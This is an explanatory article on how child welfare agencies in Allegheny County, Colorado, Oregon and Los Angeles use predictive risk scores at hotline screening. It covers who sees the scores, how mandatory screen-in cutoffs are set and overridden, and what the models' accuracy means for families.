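# Score visibility, mandatory cutoffs and overrides in child welfare screening tools

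## What is a child welfare screening score, and who decides whether to investigate?

A child welfare screening score is a number that a statistical model gives to a report of suspected child abuse or neglect. Hotline staff at a child protection agency consult it when deciding whether someone should visit the family. In *Better Together?*, their account of a randomised trial in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025) write that American agencies receive about four million such reports a year, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children, and lack the capacity to visit every home. Agencies investigate around half of the reports (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*).

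The best documented of these scores is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built it. The county's Department of Human Services still presents it as a support for professional judgment on its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have since adopted similar models.

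Hotline staff call a report a *referral*. They *screen in* a referral when they send it for investigation or assessment, and *screen out* a referral when they close it without either.

### From the phone call to the courtroom

Suppose a teacher calls the Allegheny hotline about an eight-year-old girl who keeps arriving at school hungry and says her mother drinks. The girl has a two-year-old brother. The screener, the hotline worker who takes the call, must first classify the report, because Pennsylvania law gives the county a choice about whether to investigate some reports but no choice about others.

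*Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes two categories of referral. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect fall under Pennsylvania's "child protective services" (CPS) statute. The county must begin investigating these within 24 hours, and its screening staff have no further say. Other concerns, such as a parent's substance abuse or a family's homelessness, fall under "general protective services" (GPS), and the county may either investigate or close the referral. The state limits this choice through a bulletin, described in the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *2021 Pennsylvania Child Protective Services Report*, with statewide screen-out protocols and changes to the reasons a county may give for closing a GPS report.

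The AFST applies only to GPS referrals. In 2017, 11,751 of the county's 15,768 referrals were GPS, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The county had 34 screeners and supervisors, who typically took 30 to 60 minutes to process a referral.

The teacher's report is a GPS referral. The screener records her account, identifies who else lives in the home, and looks everyone up in the county's data warehouse, which combines records from child protection, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, the county jail and other services. The screener then rates the risk to the children and their current safety. In the sequence Vaithianathan and colleagues described in 2017, the screener clicks the button that generates the AFST score only after entering these ratings.

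The screener makes a recommendation, and the supervisor decides whether to investigate. The supervisor can draw on the caller's details, the screener's recommendation and the score, and can also ask for a *field screen*, a visit to check on the children before anyone decides about a full investigation. The county's 2017 rules called for a field screen whenever an allegation affected a child of three or younger, so the two-year-old brother's age would lead to a visit even if the supervisor leaned towards closing the referral.

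If the supervisor screens the referral in, the file goes to an investigator, the caseworker who visits the family. The investigator does not see the score, which is meant to keep it from influencing the findings. The state code, in Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, gives the county 60 days to complete its assessment. If the agency thinks the home is too dangerous, it can seek to place the children in foster care, but a judge decides after hearing lawyers for the parents, the children and the county. Most families keep their children. Among children in referrals that the county investigated between 2010 and 2014, about 13% entered placement within two years, compared with about 5% of those in referrals that it closed without investigating.

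### How old records become a number from 1 to 20

To build the first version of the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues used 76,964 records, each covering one child on one referral. For every child and adult on the referral, they counted events in the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, including earlier referrals, spells in foster care, nights in jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health treatment and receipt of public benefits. They then checked which children a court had placed outside the home within two years of the referral.

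A regression turned this history into weights. The team tried more than 800 variables and kept 112, of which 71 went into the model for placement. For a new child, the computer multiplies each variable by its weight and adds the results:

p = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇₁x₇₁)

The x's are the facts in the records, the b's are the weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The final score reflects only a child's rank, not the probability itself. The team sorted the scored children by p and divided them into twenty equal groups, so each score from 1 to 20 covers about 5% of them, and a 20 means the top 5%.

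The first version scored each child twice, once for the chance of placement if the county investigated and once for the chance of a new referral if it did not. Staff saw only the highest score that any child on the referral received from either model. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give an example in which an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. They dropped the re-referral model from version 2, which replaced the original after November 2018, partly because repeated calls can result from a custody dispute and be a poor indicator of danger.

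Each step of the score covers about 5% of children, so scores of 18, 19 and 20 together cover about 15%. However, 24% of referrals met version 2's rule for high risk, which required a score in that range. The share is higher because each referral gets the highest score of any child on it, so a referral with several children has several chances to reach that range.

The steps between scores also represent unequal increases in risk. In the Colorado model that Grimon and Mills studied, fewer than 0.5% of children with a score of 1 were expected to be removed from home within two years, compared with 14% at a score of 15 and 48%, or about half, at the top score of 20. The expected removal rate therefore rises much more over the last five steps than over the first fourteen. The Colorado screen displayed these percentages in a corner, but the workers seem to have discussed only the score from 1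 to 20.

The usual measure of how well the tool ranks children is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later placed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give 50%. Version 2 reached about 76%. The developers first reported 77% for the original version, then found that siblings could have been split between the training and test data, which inflated the result, and the county revised its figure to 70%. Ranking at this level is useful for describing a large group of families but gives only weak evidence about any one family.

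The larger limitation is that the first AFST took no account of the allegation itself. It used a few facts about the call, such as whether the police or a relative had made it, but the score was the same whether the caller described an empty fridge or a broken arm. The county's training told staff this. The Colorado model also leaves out the current allegation, and Grimon and Mills report two examples from the training there. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse may well score low, but state law still requires an investigation. A child with a long history may score high on a complaint that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, and the team should close it.

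Version 2 of Allegheny's tool no longer relies on history alone. It added the category of the current allegation (truancy, neglect, caregiver substance abuse and so on) to the predictors, because screeners had always relied heavily on the allegation and leaving it out may have made the score less believable to them. A category is still much less detailed than what the teacher described. As of April 2017, about 10% of referrals received no score because the county had only basic facts, such as age and address, about the people involved.

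Placement is something the child welfare system does to a family, so a model that predicts it may be predicting the habits of caseworkers and courts. The county responds that a judge makes the decision, which keeps the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This seems only partly right, since a judge rules on cases that the agency has investigated and brought. Hospital records are better evidence that the score, although it predicts placement, also tracks harm that doctors saw. When the developers matched referrals to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, 3.14% of children with a top placement score had at some point needed treatment after a physical assault, against 0.18% of those with the lowest.

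### When a team decides

In Colorado, a team usually decides whether to investigate a referral. In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, three or four teams met each weekday morning to review the referrals received since the last meeting. Each team had about five members, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers and led by at least one supervisor. One member looked up the records while another typed notes into a shared document. Someone read the caller's full account aloud, and then one worker, typically the supervisor, looked up the scores. The team discussed the referral until it reached a unanimous decision. The teams screened in about 30% of referrals.

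The fieldwork for *Sibyl* (2021), a project on making screening models easier to use, included visits to a Colorado county before the model was in use there. Teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, including only one or two minutes of discussion. A supervisor could screen in an urgent referral without waiting for the team.

Haim and Vaithianathan describe a slightly smaller group in a large county in a Western state that they do not name. A supervisor acts as facilitator for up to three caseworkers, and the team considers up to four referrals in an hour. The supervisor has the dashboard with the score. When the hour runs out on a busy day, the supervisor decides the remaining referrals alone.

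### Two ways to be wrong

A hotline can miss a child who is in danger, or it can investigate a family that needed no visit. Haim and Vaithianathan observe that a missed child may die and that the death will bring publicity and political pressure, which gives agencies a reason to investigate too much. A needless investigation disrupts and stigmatizes the family but rarely makes the news. When the number of investigators is fixed, it also takes time away from other children who may be in danger.

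Before 2016, Allegheny's staff already had the records but lacked a consistent way to use them. Vaithianathan and colleagues (2017) wrote that a father's recent time in jail might weigh heavily in one decision and go unnoticed in the next. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also traces the tool to the difficulty of systematically using hundreds of data elements per case.

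When the developers ran their model over past referrals, they found that staff had screened out about one in four of those with the highest risk. The county also reports that staff had screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and that only 1% of these led to a placement within two years. The high-risk figure is fairly reliable, since the 2017 methodology gives the same one. The low-risk figure is less reliable, because the methodology's table shows that staff had screened in 24% of the low-risk group, half the county's number. The most likely explanation is that the two documents used different cutoffs for "low risk".

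Staff closed a quarter of the referrals in the highest group and investigated a quarter or more of those in the low group, but these percentages are not error rates. The model sorted the families using only their history, and some of the high-scoring referrals that staff closed may have contained no allegation of maltreatment. Most children in the highest group did not enter placement within two years, but about 22% did, compared with about 2% in the low group. The screening process is therefore probably missing something that the records could supply.

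### Three choices about discretion

An agency that buys a score still has to decide how to use it in screening decisions. *Visibility* covers who sees the score, when they see it, and whether it appears as a number, a colour or a label. A *cutoff* is a score at which a rule takes effect. *Override authority* determines who may decide against that rule and what they must do to justify doing so.

Allegheny now uses all of these, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. If a referral scores 18 or more and the home has a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software sets the decision to screen in. If it scores 12 or less and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" sets the decision to screen out. Supervisors can change either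 decision. For all other referrals, staff see the number and decide for themselves. The Colorado trial had no such cutoff, so teams could look at the number or ignore it.

A *default* is a decision that stands unless an authorised person changes it, and an *override* is a decision against the default. Where there is no default, as in Colorado, a team that closes a referral with a score of 19 has departed from the score but has not made an override, and it needs nobody's permission.

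Each choice can shift judgment towards the model in a different way. *Anchoring* occurs when a number or label that someone sees first influences their later judgment. A screener reading about a bruised arm may take the bruise for a sign of violence after seeing a score of 18, but for the result of a bicycle fall after seeing a 3. Allegheny's original sequence, in which screeners entered their ratings before seeing the score, should weaken this effect, as should Colorado's practice of having screeners read the allegation first.

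*Automation bias* means following a computer's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Allegheny's data warehouse sometimes lists one person under two identity numbers, and the score can miss records under the second number. A screener shows automation bias if they have just read about a father's jail term in those records but still treat a score of 4 as proof that the household has few problems.

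Defaults influence decisions because changing them takes effort, as well as because people trust the score. A supervisor late in a shift might close a borderline referral if the form were blank. If the software has already selected "screen in" and requires a written reason to change it, she may leave the selection alone even if she doesn't trust the score, because that is easier and nobody will ask her to explain a visit that turned up nothing.

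## Who sees the score, and why is it kept from investigators?

In Allegheny, the supervisor who decides whether to investigate is the last person to see the risk score. A referral she screens in goes to one of five regional offices or stays with the intake office. Neither the investigator who takes it on nor the judge who may later decide whether the child goes into foster care sees the score. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of documents from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), describes this approach as "conservative" and states that the county had allowed no exceptions.

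The reasons for the rule are only partly on record. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported in 2017, without giving the arguments, that the developers and the county had debated at length how to show the score to hotline staff and whether investigators should see it too. In three hours of training before the launch, the county told screeners not to share scores when discussing a referral with anyone who might later investigate it. The training also covered stigma, misplaced confidence in the scores, and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits an existing belief and neglecting the rest. Those themes came from an ethics review that the county had commissioned.

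### What the ethics reviewers asked for

Two academics, Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley and Tim Dare of Auckland, reviewed the plans before the tool went live. Their review and the county's reply appear in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). The county called the reviewers independent, but Vaithianathan and colleagues list both as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. Their membership doesn't make their arguments wrong.

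Dare and Gambrill argued that the county had to compare the tool's harms with those of the practice it replaced, because screeners were already making mistakes and some were probably already drawing conclusions from a family's poverty. They thought the tool would do less harm, provided the county followed their recommendations, and that it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate predictor available.

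The reviewers were concerned that labelling a parent high risk would stigmatize her for something she may never do. The label often falls on people who already face disapproval, and it may make the feared harm more likely. The reviewers recommended that the county give scores only to people with suitable training who needed them to protect children. The training should explain that the tool would flag some safe families and miss some dangerous ones. It should also teach staff to guard against confirmation bias and not to treat a high-scoring family as though the harm had already happened.

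Allegheny's rule is stricter than anything its reviewers asked for, because these conditions don't rule out investigators. The county could have trained them, and an investigator could reasonably say that the score would help her protect a child.

The stricter rule does strengthen an argument that the reviewers relied on. They accepted that the county's records contain racial disparities and that a long history with the agency may make a family look more dangerous than it is. But they argued that a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out the actual risk. The visit is a weaker check on the score if the professional has already seen it.

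In its reply to Dare and Gambrill, Allegheny County DHS declared overall agreement and disagreed on only one point. It wrote that only trained workers with a direct need would see the score, that the score should never override their clinical judgment, and that the investigation would help to confirm or correct the screening decision. Dare and Gambrill had also wanted protocols for using information about relatives and other adults who were not the main concern of the call. The county answered that this was not a relevant concern, because the tool used only data that screeners could already open and only those same staff would see the result. The second reason depends on keeping access narrow, so the county would need a new justification if it gave the score to anyone else.

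### Why an investigator might do better without it

Suppose the teacher's referral about the hungry eight-year-old scored 19. An investigator who knows this may take a nearly empty fridge as part of a pattern of neglect and ask few questions about it. An investigator who doesn't know the score may ask about the fridge and learn that the mother gets paid tomorrow. Hearing that the family had a low score, such as 3, could instead lead an investigator to accept the mother's account of her own drinking too quickly.

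In both cases the investigator's findings would appear to confirm the score. A supervisor reading the file would think the records and the visit were independent pieces of evidence, when the records had shaped the visit. The visit is most valuable as a separate source of information.

Withholding the score also makes the tool easier to evaluate. According to Allegheny County DHS, between December 2016 and November 2018 investigators opened a case for services in 45% of the investigated referrals in the highest risk category, compared with 35% in the lowest. Because the investigators had not seen the scores, the gap is some evidence that the model identifies problems that people also find when they visit, though investigators may have been reacting to parts of the same family history. If they had seen the scores, the gap might have reflected only their deference to the model.

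The same problem can affect later versions of a model. The AFST is trained on past placements. If investigators open more cases because a score is high, some of those cases will end in placement, and the next version will be trained on placements that the previous version helped to cause. Hiding the score from investigators reduces this feedback but doesn't remove it, since a high score still makes an investigation more likely.

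The argument is even stronger for judges. The county relies on their independence when it defends its choice to predict placement, and a judge who had seen the prediction would be less independent of it. The objection is that parents' lawyers can't challenge a score they never see, even when it contributed to the visit that started the case. Giving the score to the court would let them challenge it, but the judge would then see it too.

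### What the investigator loses

Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, adopted a similar tool in February 2019 and had the same argument about whether investigators should see the score. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) sets out both sides. The argument for telling investigators is that a high score can persuade the screening team to send someone even when the allegation looks minor. An investigator who doesn't know the score finds that the complaint amounts to little and doesn't understand why she is there. If the team wanted to offer the family help before things got worse, it loses that chance.

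The argument against showing investigators the score was that it could interfere with their clinical judgment. Douglas County withheld it "at this stage", again describing the choice as conservative. The rule is harder to keep there than in Allegheny because Douglas draws its screening teams from about 30 front-line staff who may also investigate. The county tries not to assign an investigation to a caseworker who sat on the team that screened the referral.

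By 2019, Allegheny County DHS had its own doubts about keeping the score from investigators. It still thought the rule had been right, but wrote that too many high-risk families were either not receiving services or not getting the right priority once they did. It planned to consider giving the score to the manager who sets response times and staffing, or to investigators' supervisors, so that they could check the work on high-risk cases. It would also consider using the score to choose cases for quality review, and even to replace the state's required risk assessment.

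The service figures only partly support this concern. More than half of the investigated referrals in the top category did not lead to services. Investigators may have missed the importance of a long history, or they may have found that the family was now coping. Both explanations are consistent with the percentages.

Another objection to hiding the score is that investigators can guess it. They can infer little from an assignment alone. In the developers' historical data, about 24% of referrals fell in the top risk group. If staff screened in each group at the rates the county later reported, that group would make up roughly 32% of the scored referrals that reached an investigator. But an investigator who knows that high scores make investigation the default can infer a high score when she receives a complaint that looks trivial. Her guess may do more harm than the actual score would, because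 the county trained hotline staff to interpret scores but did not train investigators.

An agency could avoid part of this problem by sharing the history without the ranking. Los Angeles County built something close to this for supervisors, an "investigation overview report" that collects selected facts used by the model and details that supervisors often look for and struggle to find in the old case management system. From a similar summary, an investigator could learn that a court had removed an older sibling without learning that the family ranked in the top 5%. The removal might still affect how she interprets what she sees in the home, but she could ask about it, whereas a score of 20 gives her nothing specific to ask about.

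### Los Angeles scores the referral after the hotline has decided

Los Angeles uses its model at the stage where Allegheny hides the score. The model scores every referral after hotline staff have screened it in. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) explained in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* that they had placed the model between decision points to support decisions without dictating them.

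The model ranks investigations and sorts them into ten groups. A referral in the top group that involves a child aged ten or younger receives an "Enhanced Support" flag, which calls for closer supervision of the investigation. In the test data, 57% of children in the top group entered foster care within two years, compared with 8% of the other children investigated.

Supervisors were told which cases were among the most complex because staff were inexperienced. One supervisor told the project in 2020 that the department had hired 3,000 workers within four years and that its supervisors were "very, very young" too. A supervisor who knows that a new worker has one of these cases can check it earlier and more often.

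According to the county's documents, the flags go to supervisors and managers. *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (Kalisher and Abendroth, 2022) describes the pilot's first version, in which the flag appeared on an existing report called "Open Referrals by Days Open", with a new data summary for supervisors. By 2026 the county had a dedicated supervision tool that investigators could not access, according to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026). An investigator may still infer that her case is flagged if her supervisor starts asking more questions than usual.

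Investigators can learn directly that the model has flagged a family as low risk. In July 2025 three offices began a process called Enhanced Referral Review, which uses the model to find investigations that managers might safely close. To qualify, a referral must score in the bottom half and allow five days for a response. It cannot involve the more serious allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse, or a family with certain kinds of child protection history. Over five months the process flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations. The supervisor and a manager receive an email, but investigators help gather information and join the review. In the Torrance office, if the group decides not to close the referral, the same investigator keeps the case and visits the family knowing that the model rated it low risk.

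This could matter because a low score sometimes means only that the agency knows little about a family. All three offices told interviewers that the process had flagged some neglect referrals in which the caller's account clearly required an investigation. Typically the family had little history in the system. In a separate review in Los Angeles, staff examined 40 referrals of Black children that the hotline had screened in despite low scores. All 40 had ended without a substantiated allegation or an open case. Staff still concluded that the hotline had been right to act, because many of the families needed follow-up and services to keep the children safe. Many of the referrals involved domestic violence.

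Neither Allegheny's evaluation nor a randomised trial of the tool in Douglas County can show whether withholding the score improves investigations. Allegheny barred all investigators from seeing it, and the Douglas trial randomized screening teams rather than investigators. A direct test would randomly choose which investigators of screened-in families see the score.

The Los Angeles pilot gives a good reason to take the case for sharing scores seriously. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that deaths and near-deaths were 23% lower after flagged investigations in the pilot offices than after equally high-risk investigations in other offices, a statistically significant difference. Workers in the pilot offices also made more contacts with families and with people who knew them. But the offices may differ in other ways, and the pilot combined the flag with extra supervision. The results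 therefore support giving the information to a supervisor who has instructions to act on it much more than they support giving investigators the score.

Los Angeles acted on the result by expanding its pilot, which began in three offices in 2021, to all 19 offices by June 2026.

### Who sees what, and when

The agencies also differ in how they present the score. The table includes the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial. That county used a model similar to Douglas's but showed the score at a different time.

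| Agency | Who sees it | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Screeners and their supervisors; not investigators or courts | After the screener rates risk and safety (2017 procedure) | A number from 1 to 20, or a protocol label |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Screening teams, and supervisors handling "Youth-in-Crisis" referrals; not investigators | The day after the call; teams see it once they have reached a decision | A number from 1 to 20 |
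| County in Grimon and Mills's trial, Colorado | Screening teams | After someone reads out the caller's account, before discussion | A number from 1 to 20, with removal rates in a corner |
| Oregon (since withdrawn) | Screening workers | After data entry, before the decision | Two scores per child, each from 1 to 4 |
| Los Angeles County | Supervisors and managers; investigators lack access to the tool but can join low-risk reviews | After the hotline screens the referral in | A high-risk or low-risk flag |

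Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, which the state has since withdrawn, gave each child two scores, as Allegheny's first version did. Its second score predicted a later investigation rather than just a new referral. In a November 2019 description of the tool, Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) explained that it used only four levels to leave workers less room to form their own cutoffs. On a scale of 1 to 100, it said, a worker might come to expect a score above 40 before investigating a report about a girl, but above 50 for a boy.

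The drawback is a loss of detail. On the removal scale, 61% of children in the state's historical data would have scored 2, so for most families the screener would have learned only that removal was somewhat less likely than average. The top level was much more informative. Only 3% of children reached it, and 55% of them were later removed.

Oregon's levels also hid an adjustment for race from screeners. The state set different thresholds for different racial and ethnic groups to make the model's rates of false alarms and misses more equal across them. Two children with the same estimated chance of removal could therefore receive different scores. The state's measure of balance, on which 1 means equal error rates, rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while the removal model's accuracy fell from 81% to 79%.

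### Should a person judge first?

An agency can show a score to the right people but do so too early. These counties' safeguards differ in how much work a person must finish before seeing the score.

In Oregon, the screener entered the details of the report, waited about nine seconds for the scores, confirmed that she had reviewed them and then decided. Oregon DHS chose this order to avoid *priming*, meaning that seeing the score early would influence what followed. It also worried that workers might gather less information, or change what they entered to get the score they wanted. Entering the facts first keeps the score from influencing the data, but the score can still influence the decision because the screener doesn't have to commit to a view before seeing it.

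Allegheny's 2017 procedure required more, since the screener had to rate both risk and safety before running the tool. These ratings gave the county a record of her judgment without the score, but they were not a recommendation about whether to investigate. She made that recommendation after seeing the score. The supervisor, who made the final decision, had no equivalent step. In the published sequence, she received the score during the consultation at which she decided, so she had less protection than the screener from anchoring on it.

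Douglas went furthest, having staff practise on recent referrals about three months before the launch. They made a decision before seeing the score, then discussed whether to change their decision. Staff strongly agreed that the scores made them look beyond the immediate allegation and think more critically. Their answers are evidence of how they felt, but don't show that their decisions improved.

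The county then spent four weeks trying both orders, first showing teams the score before they discussed a referral and later only after they had made a preliminary decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues record the arguments from Douglas for each order. Showing the score first might save time and reduce confirmation bias, because the team would know the family's history before forming an opinion based on the allegation. But staff feared that a team that saw a high score first would screen the referral in without thinking further. The county chose to show the score after the preliminary decision.

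Confirmation bias is thus cited both for withholding the score and for showing it early. The ethics reviewers in Pennsylvania feared that staff would look for evidence to fit the score, while some in Douglas thought an early score might keep staff from looking for evidence to fit the allegation. Both concerns are plausible. The information that staff see first has more influence, so delaying the score gives more influence to the caller's account.

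A late score has other drawbacks. Five people who have just agreed to close a referral may not want to reopen it, particularly with more referrals waiting. The Douglas team sees the score before it records its decision, so if it changes its mind, the file may not include its initial view. The county also planned for managers to review decisions to close high-scoring referrals as they were made, but to review low-scoring referrals that a team had screened in only periodically and in retrospect. A team that wants to avoid questions therefore has more reason to change its decision to match a high score than a low one.

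Putting human judgment first can also fail if the score arrives too late. In late 2017 Allegheny's hotline was short of staff and overwhelmed with calls. According to Allegheny County DHS, workers began sorting referrals as serious, possibly serious or probably not serious before completing the usual review or running the tool. Some families in the last group turned out to have high scores, but staff sometimes didn't discover this for a week or two. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county admitted it was lucky to notice. It has since added monitoring that shows supervisors how referrals are moving through the process.

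## How is a mandatory screen-in cutoff set, and what does it require?

A screener can ignore a score unless the agency attaches a rule to it. Allegheny has had such a rule since it started using its tool in August 2016. If any child on a referral had a high enough placement score, the screener saw the score and an alert reading "mandatory screen-in". On other scored referrals, the screener saw the score and a category (high, medium or low), and staff decided for themselves whether to screen in the referral.

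The rule was less strict than "mandatory" suggests. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that screeners had to accept referrals for an in-person investigation if they met the cutoff, but that supervisors could override the requirement at their discretion. Supervisors often did so, and the county documented and reviewed the overrides. In training, the county told staff that the tool did not dictate the response to any referral and that they could close referrals with high scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes guidelines that strongly encouraged investigation.

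The number shown beside the alert was the highest score that any child on the referral received from either of the two original models, but the alert depended only on the placement model. Two referrals could therefore both show a 19 and be treated differently. A child's placement score of 19 would trigger the alert, but if the 19 was a re-referral score and the child's placement score was 9, staff would decide whether to screen the referral in.

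### Drawing the line at fatal and near-fatal abuse

The developers chose the cutoff using *Act 33 events*, cases in which maltreatment killed or critically injured a child, named after the Pennsylvania law that provides for their review. Preventing these events was the county leadership's greatest priority, but there were too few of them to train a model on. The team therefore trained the model to predict placement, then used the Act 33 cases to set the cutoff on the placement scale, aiming to capture as many of them as possible.

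That aim alone can't determine the cutoff, because a cutoff of 1 would capture every scored case by sending an investigator to every family with a score. The number of investigations also has to be limited, but the methodology report does not state a limit. It reports only that the chosen cutoff would have flagged 24% of past referrals and 60 of the 123 referrals (49%) linked to Act 33 events. The county's later summary puts the cutoff at 18.

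| Category | Share of past referrals | Act 33 cases | Placement within two years | Share that staff had screened in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 60 | 22.3% | 75% |
| High | 27% | 37 | 8.9% | 49% |
| Medium | 28% | 19 | 4.4% | 36% |
| Low | 20% | 7 | 1.8% | 24% |

A random 24% of referrals would have included about 30 of the 123 Act 33 cases, but the flagged group included twice that many. The "high" group included 37, compared with about 33 expected by chance. Act 33 cases were concentrated above the cutoff, which is some reason to set it there.

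A county can also set a cutoff without a model. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested a rule under which a referral is high risk if anyone on it has had at least two referrals in the past year. The rule flagged 21% of referrals, and 15% of those flagged led to placement within two years. When the team used the model to flag the same number, the placement rate was 27%. A screener can apply the simple rule from memory and explain it to a parent, but it would send investigators to many more families whose children were not going to enter foster care than the model would.

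The team also tried a model that included race. It caught the same 49% of Act 33 cases, so they recommended leaving race out.

### What the 60 cases cannot show

The developers counted children who had an Act 33 event at any time, including children who were first referred only after it happened, so the 49% is not a forecast. A near-fatal injury can lead to an investigation, services and foster care, which all add to a child's records. If someone calls the hotline about the same child a year later, those records can raise the score. The higher score then reflects an injury that has already happened and that the screener could see in the same files.

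The developers looked for referrals that might have served as a warning, counting only those made more than 50 days before an Act 33 event to ensure that the event was a new incident. They found 21 children. Staff had screened out ten of them (48%), close to the 52% of all GPS referrals that staff screened out between 2010 and 2016. In this tiny sample, screeners seem to have done little better than chance at identifying children who would later die or be critically injured because of maltreatment.

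The model could score 18 of these earlier referrals, and half of them scored 15 or more. Since the cutoff was a score of 18, the rule would have flagged at most nine. This is too few cases to estimate a catch rate. The developers wrote that they used Act 33 events as a proxy for high-risk families, not because the county could have prevented these particular ones.

Vaithianathan and colleagues ran a better test in 2019, when they built Version 2. They counted only events that happened more than 50 days after the referral. Each additional point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, a statistically significant result. If the effect is the same at every step, a child who scores 20 has a risk about 1.4 per 1,000 higher than a child who scores 1. The score therefore has some predictive value for deaths and near-deaths, but they remain very rare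 even among the highest scorers.

Another weakness of the placement rates in the table is that they come from the full set of past referrals, including the records the team used to set the model's weights. Models usually do better on such records than on new ones. The team measured ranking accuracy on separate records, but some children in those records had siblings in the records used to set the weights. This inflated the accuracy figure too, and the county later lowered it.

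The same flaw probably also inflated the results for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, which the developers tried in early 2017. They measured its accuracy at 88% and calculated that flagging the riskiest 25% with it would catch 77% of the children who later entered placement, compared with 58% for the existing model. They recommended adding a random forest flag. In the tests for Version 2, which kept all the children on a referral together, the random forest's accuracy was 76%, almost exactly the same as that of the simpler method they chose. The data had also changed, so the flawed split may not account for the whole drop.

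The cutoff also flags many children unlike those in the cases that guided it. According to the 2017 methodology, the vast majority of fatal and critical maltreatment happens to children aged six or younger. Yet Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that many of the flagged children are older, with long histories in the system and allegations that don't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. The county defends their high scores by citing hospital data showing that these children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. That risk is a good reason to offer a troubled teenager help, but it isn't why the county chose the cutoff. The county also suggested finding ways to help these young people outside the child welfare system.

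### What it would cost to move the line

If 24% of the county's 11,751 GPS referrals in 2017 crossed the cutoff, the rule produced about 2,800 flags that year, or nearly eight a day. The actual number may have been closer to 2,500, because about a tenth of referrals received no score.

At the historical rates, about 630 of those 2,800 flagged referrals would lead to foster care placement within two years and about 2,200 would not. Referrals below the cutoff would lead to about 510 more placements, so the flagged referrals would account for just over half of the total.

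If supervisors never overrode the rule, it would add about 700 investigations a year, or two a day. The rule covers 2,800 referrals, but staff had already been screening in 75% of them. Screening out the low-scoring group would make room for most of the added investigations, because that group would contain about 2,350 referrals and staff would investigate roughly 560 of them at the old rate. A county that wants to investigate more high-scoring families without hiring anyone therefore has a reason to add a second rule for low scores.

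The developers' comparison with simple rules also shows what happens when the model flags more or fewer referrals. The table applies the placement rates from that comparison to the 2017 referral volume and rounds the results.

| Share of referrals flagged | Flags per year | Flags with a later placement | Flags with no later placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1,530 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 21% | 2,470 | 670 | 1,800 |
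| 42% | 4,940 | 990 | 3,950 |

These rates are not fully consistent with the 22.3% for the actual cutoff, probably because the developers used a different sample, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. If the county raised its cutoff so that the flagged share fell from 21% to 13%, it would flag about 750 fewer families with no later placement, but it would also miss about 190 referrals that did end in placement. If it lowered the cutoff to flag 42%, it would catch about 320 more of these referrals but add about 2,150 flags with no later placement. Each additional placement caught therefore comes with about four flags without a placement when the flagged share goes from 13% to 21%, and nearly seven when it goes from 21% to 42%.

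Far fewer flagged referrals involve a death or critical injury. The average chance of such an event, known as an Act 33 event, was about 0.1% in the developers' data, and the rate in the flagged group was twice that. Roughly two in a thousand flagged referrals would involve an Act 33 event, including events that had already happened.

How bad this trade is depends on how a visit affects the family. Logic(s)'s *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk*, a 2023 essay by critics of the tool, points out that most American child welfare investigations close without a finding of maltreatment, and that families describe them as frightening, invasive and stigmatizing. But an investigation that doesn't lead to placement may still bring help that allows the child to stay at home, and a later placement doesn't prove that the visit was right. The columns are therefore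 not a very good count of useful and needless visits, though they are the best available.

### One child's score decides for the whole family

The cutoff applies to the highest-scoring child on a referral, even if the call was about another child. The developers scored every child because staff already had to assess all the children on a referral, and because staff told them that the choice of which child to record as the "victim" was somewhat arbitrary.

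A consequence is that larger families cross the line more often. Scores of 18 to 20 cover about 15% of children, so each child has an 85% chance of scoring below the cutoff. If the scores of siblings were independent, the chance that at least one of n children reaches it would be:

1 − 0.85ⁿ

This gives 15% for one child, 28% for two and 48% for four. Assuming that siblings' scores are independent exaggerates the effect of family size, because siblings usually share parents, an address and much of their history. If siblings always had identical scores, a family with four children would reach the cutoff no more often than a family with one, and the real effect is somewhere between these two cases. The formula also assumes that a child from a large family is no more likely than an only child to get a high score, which may be wrong because the model uses the number of children as a predictor.

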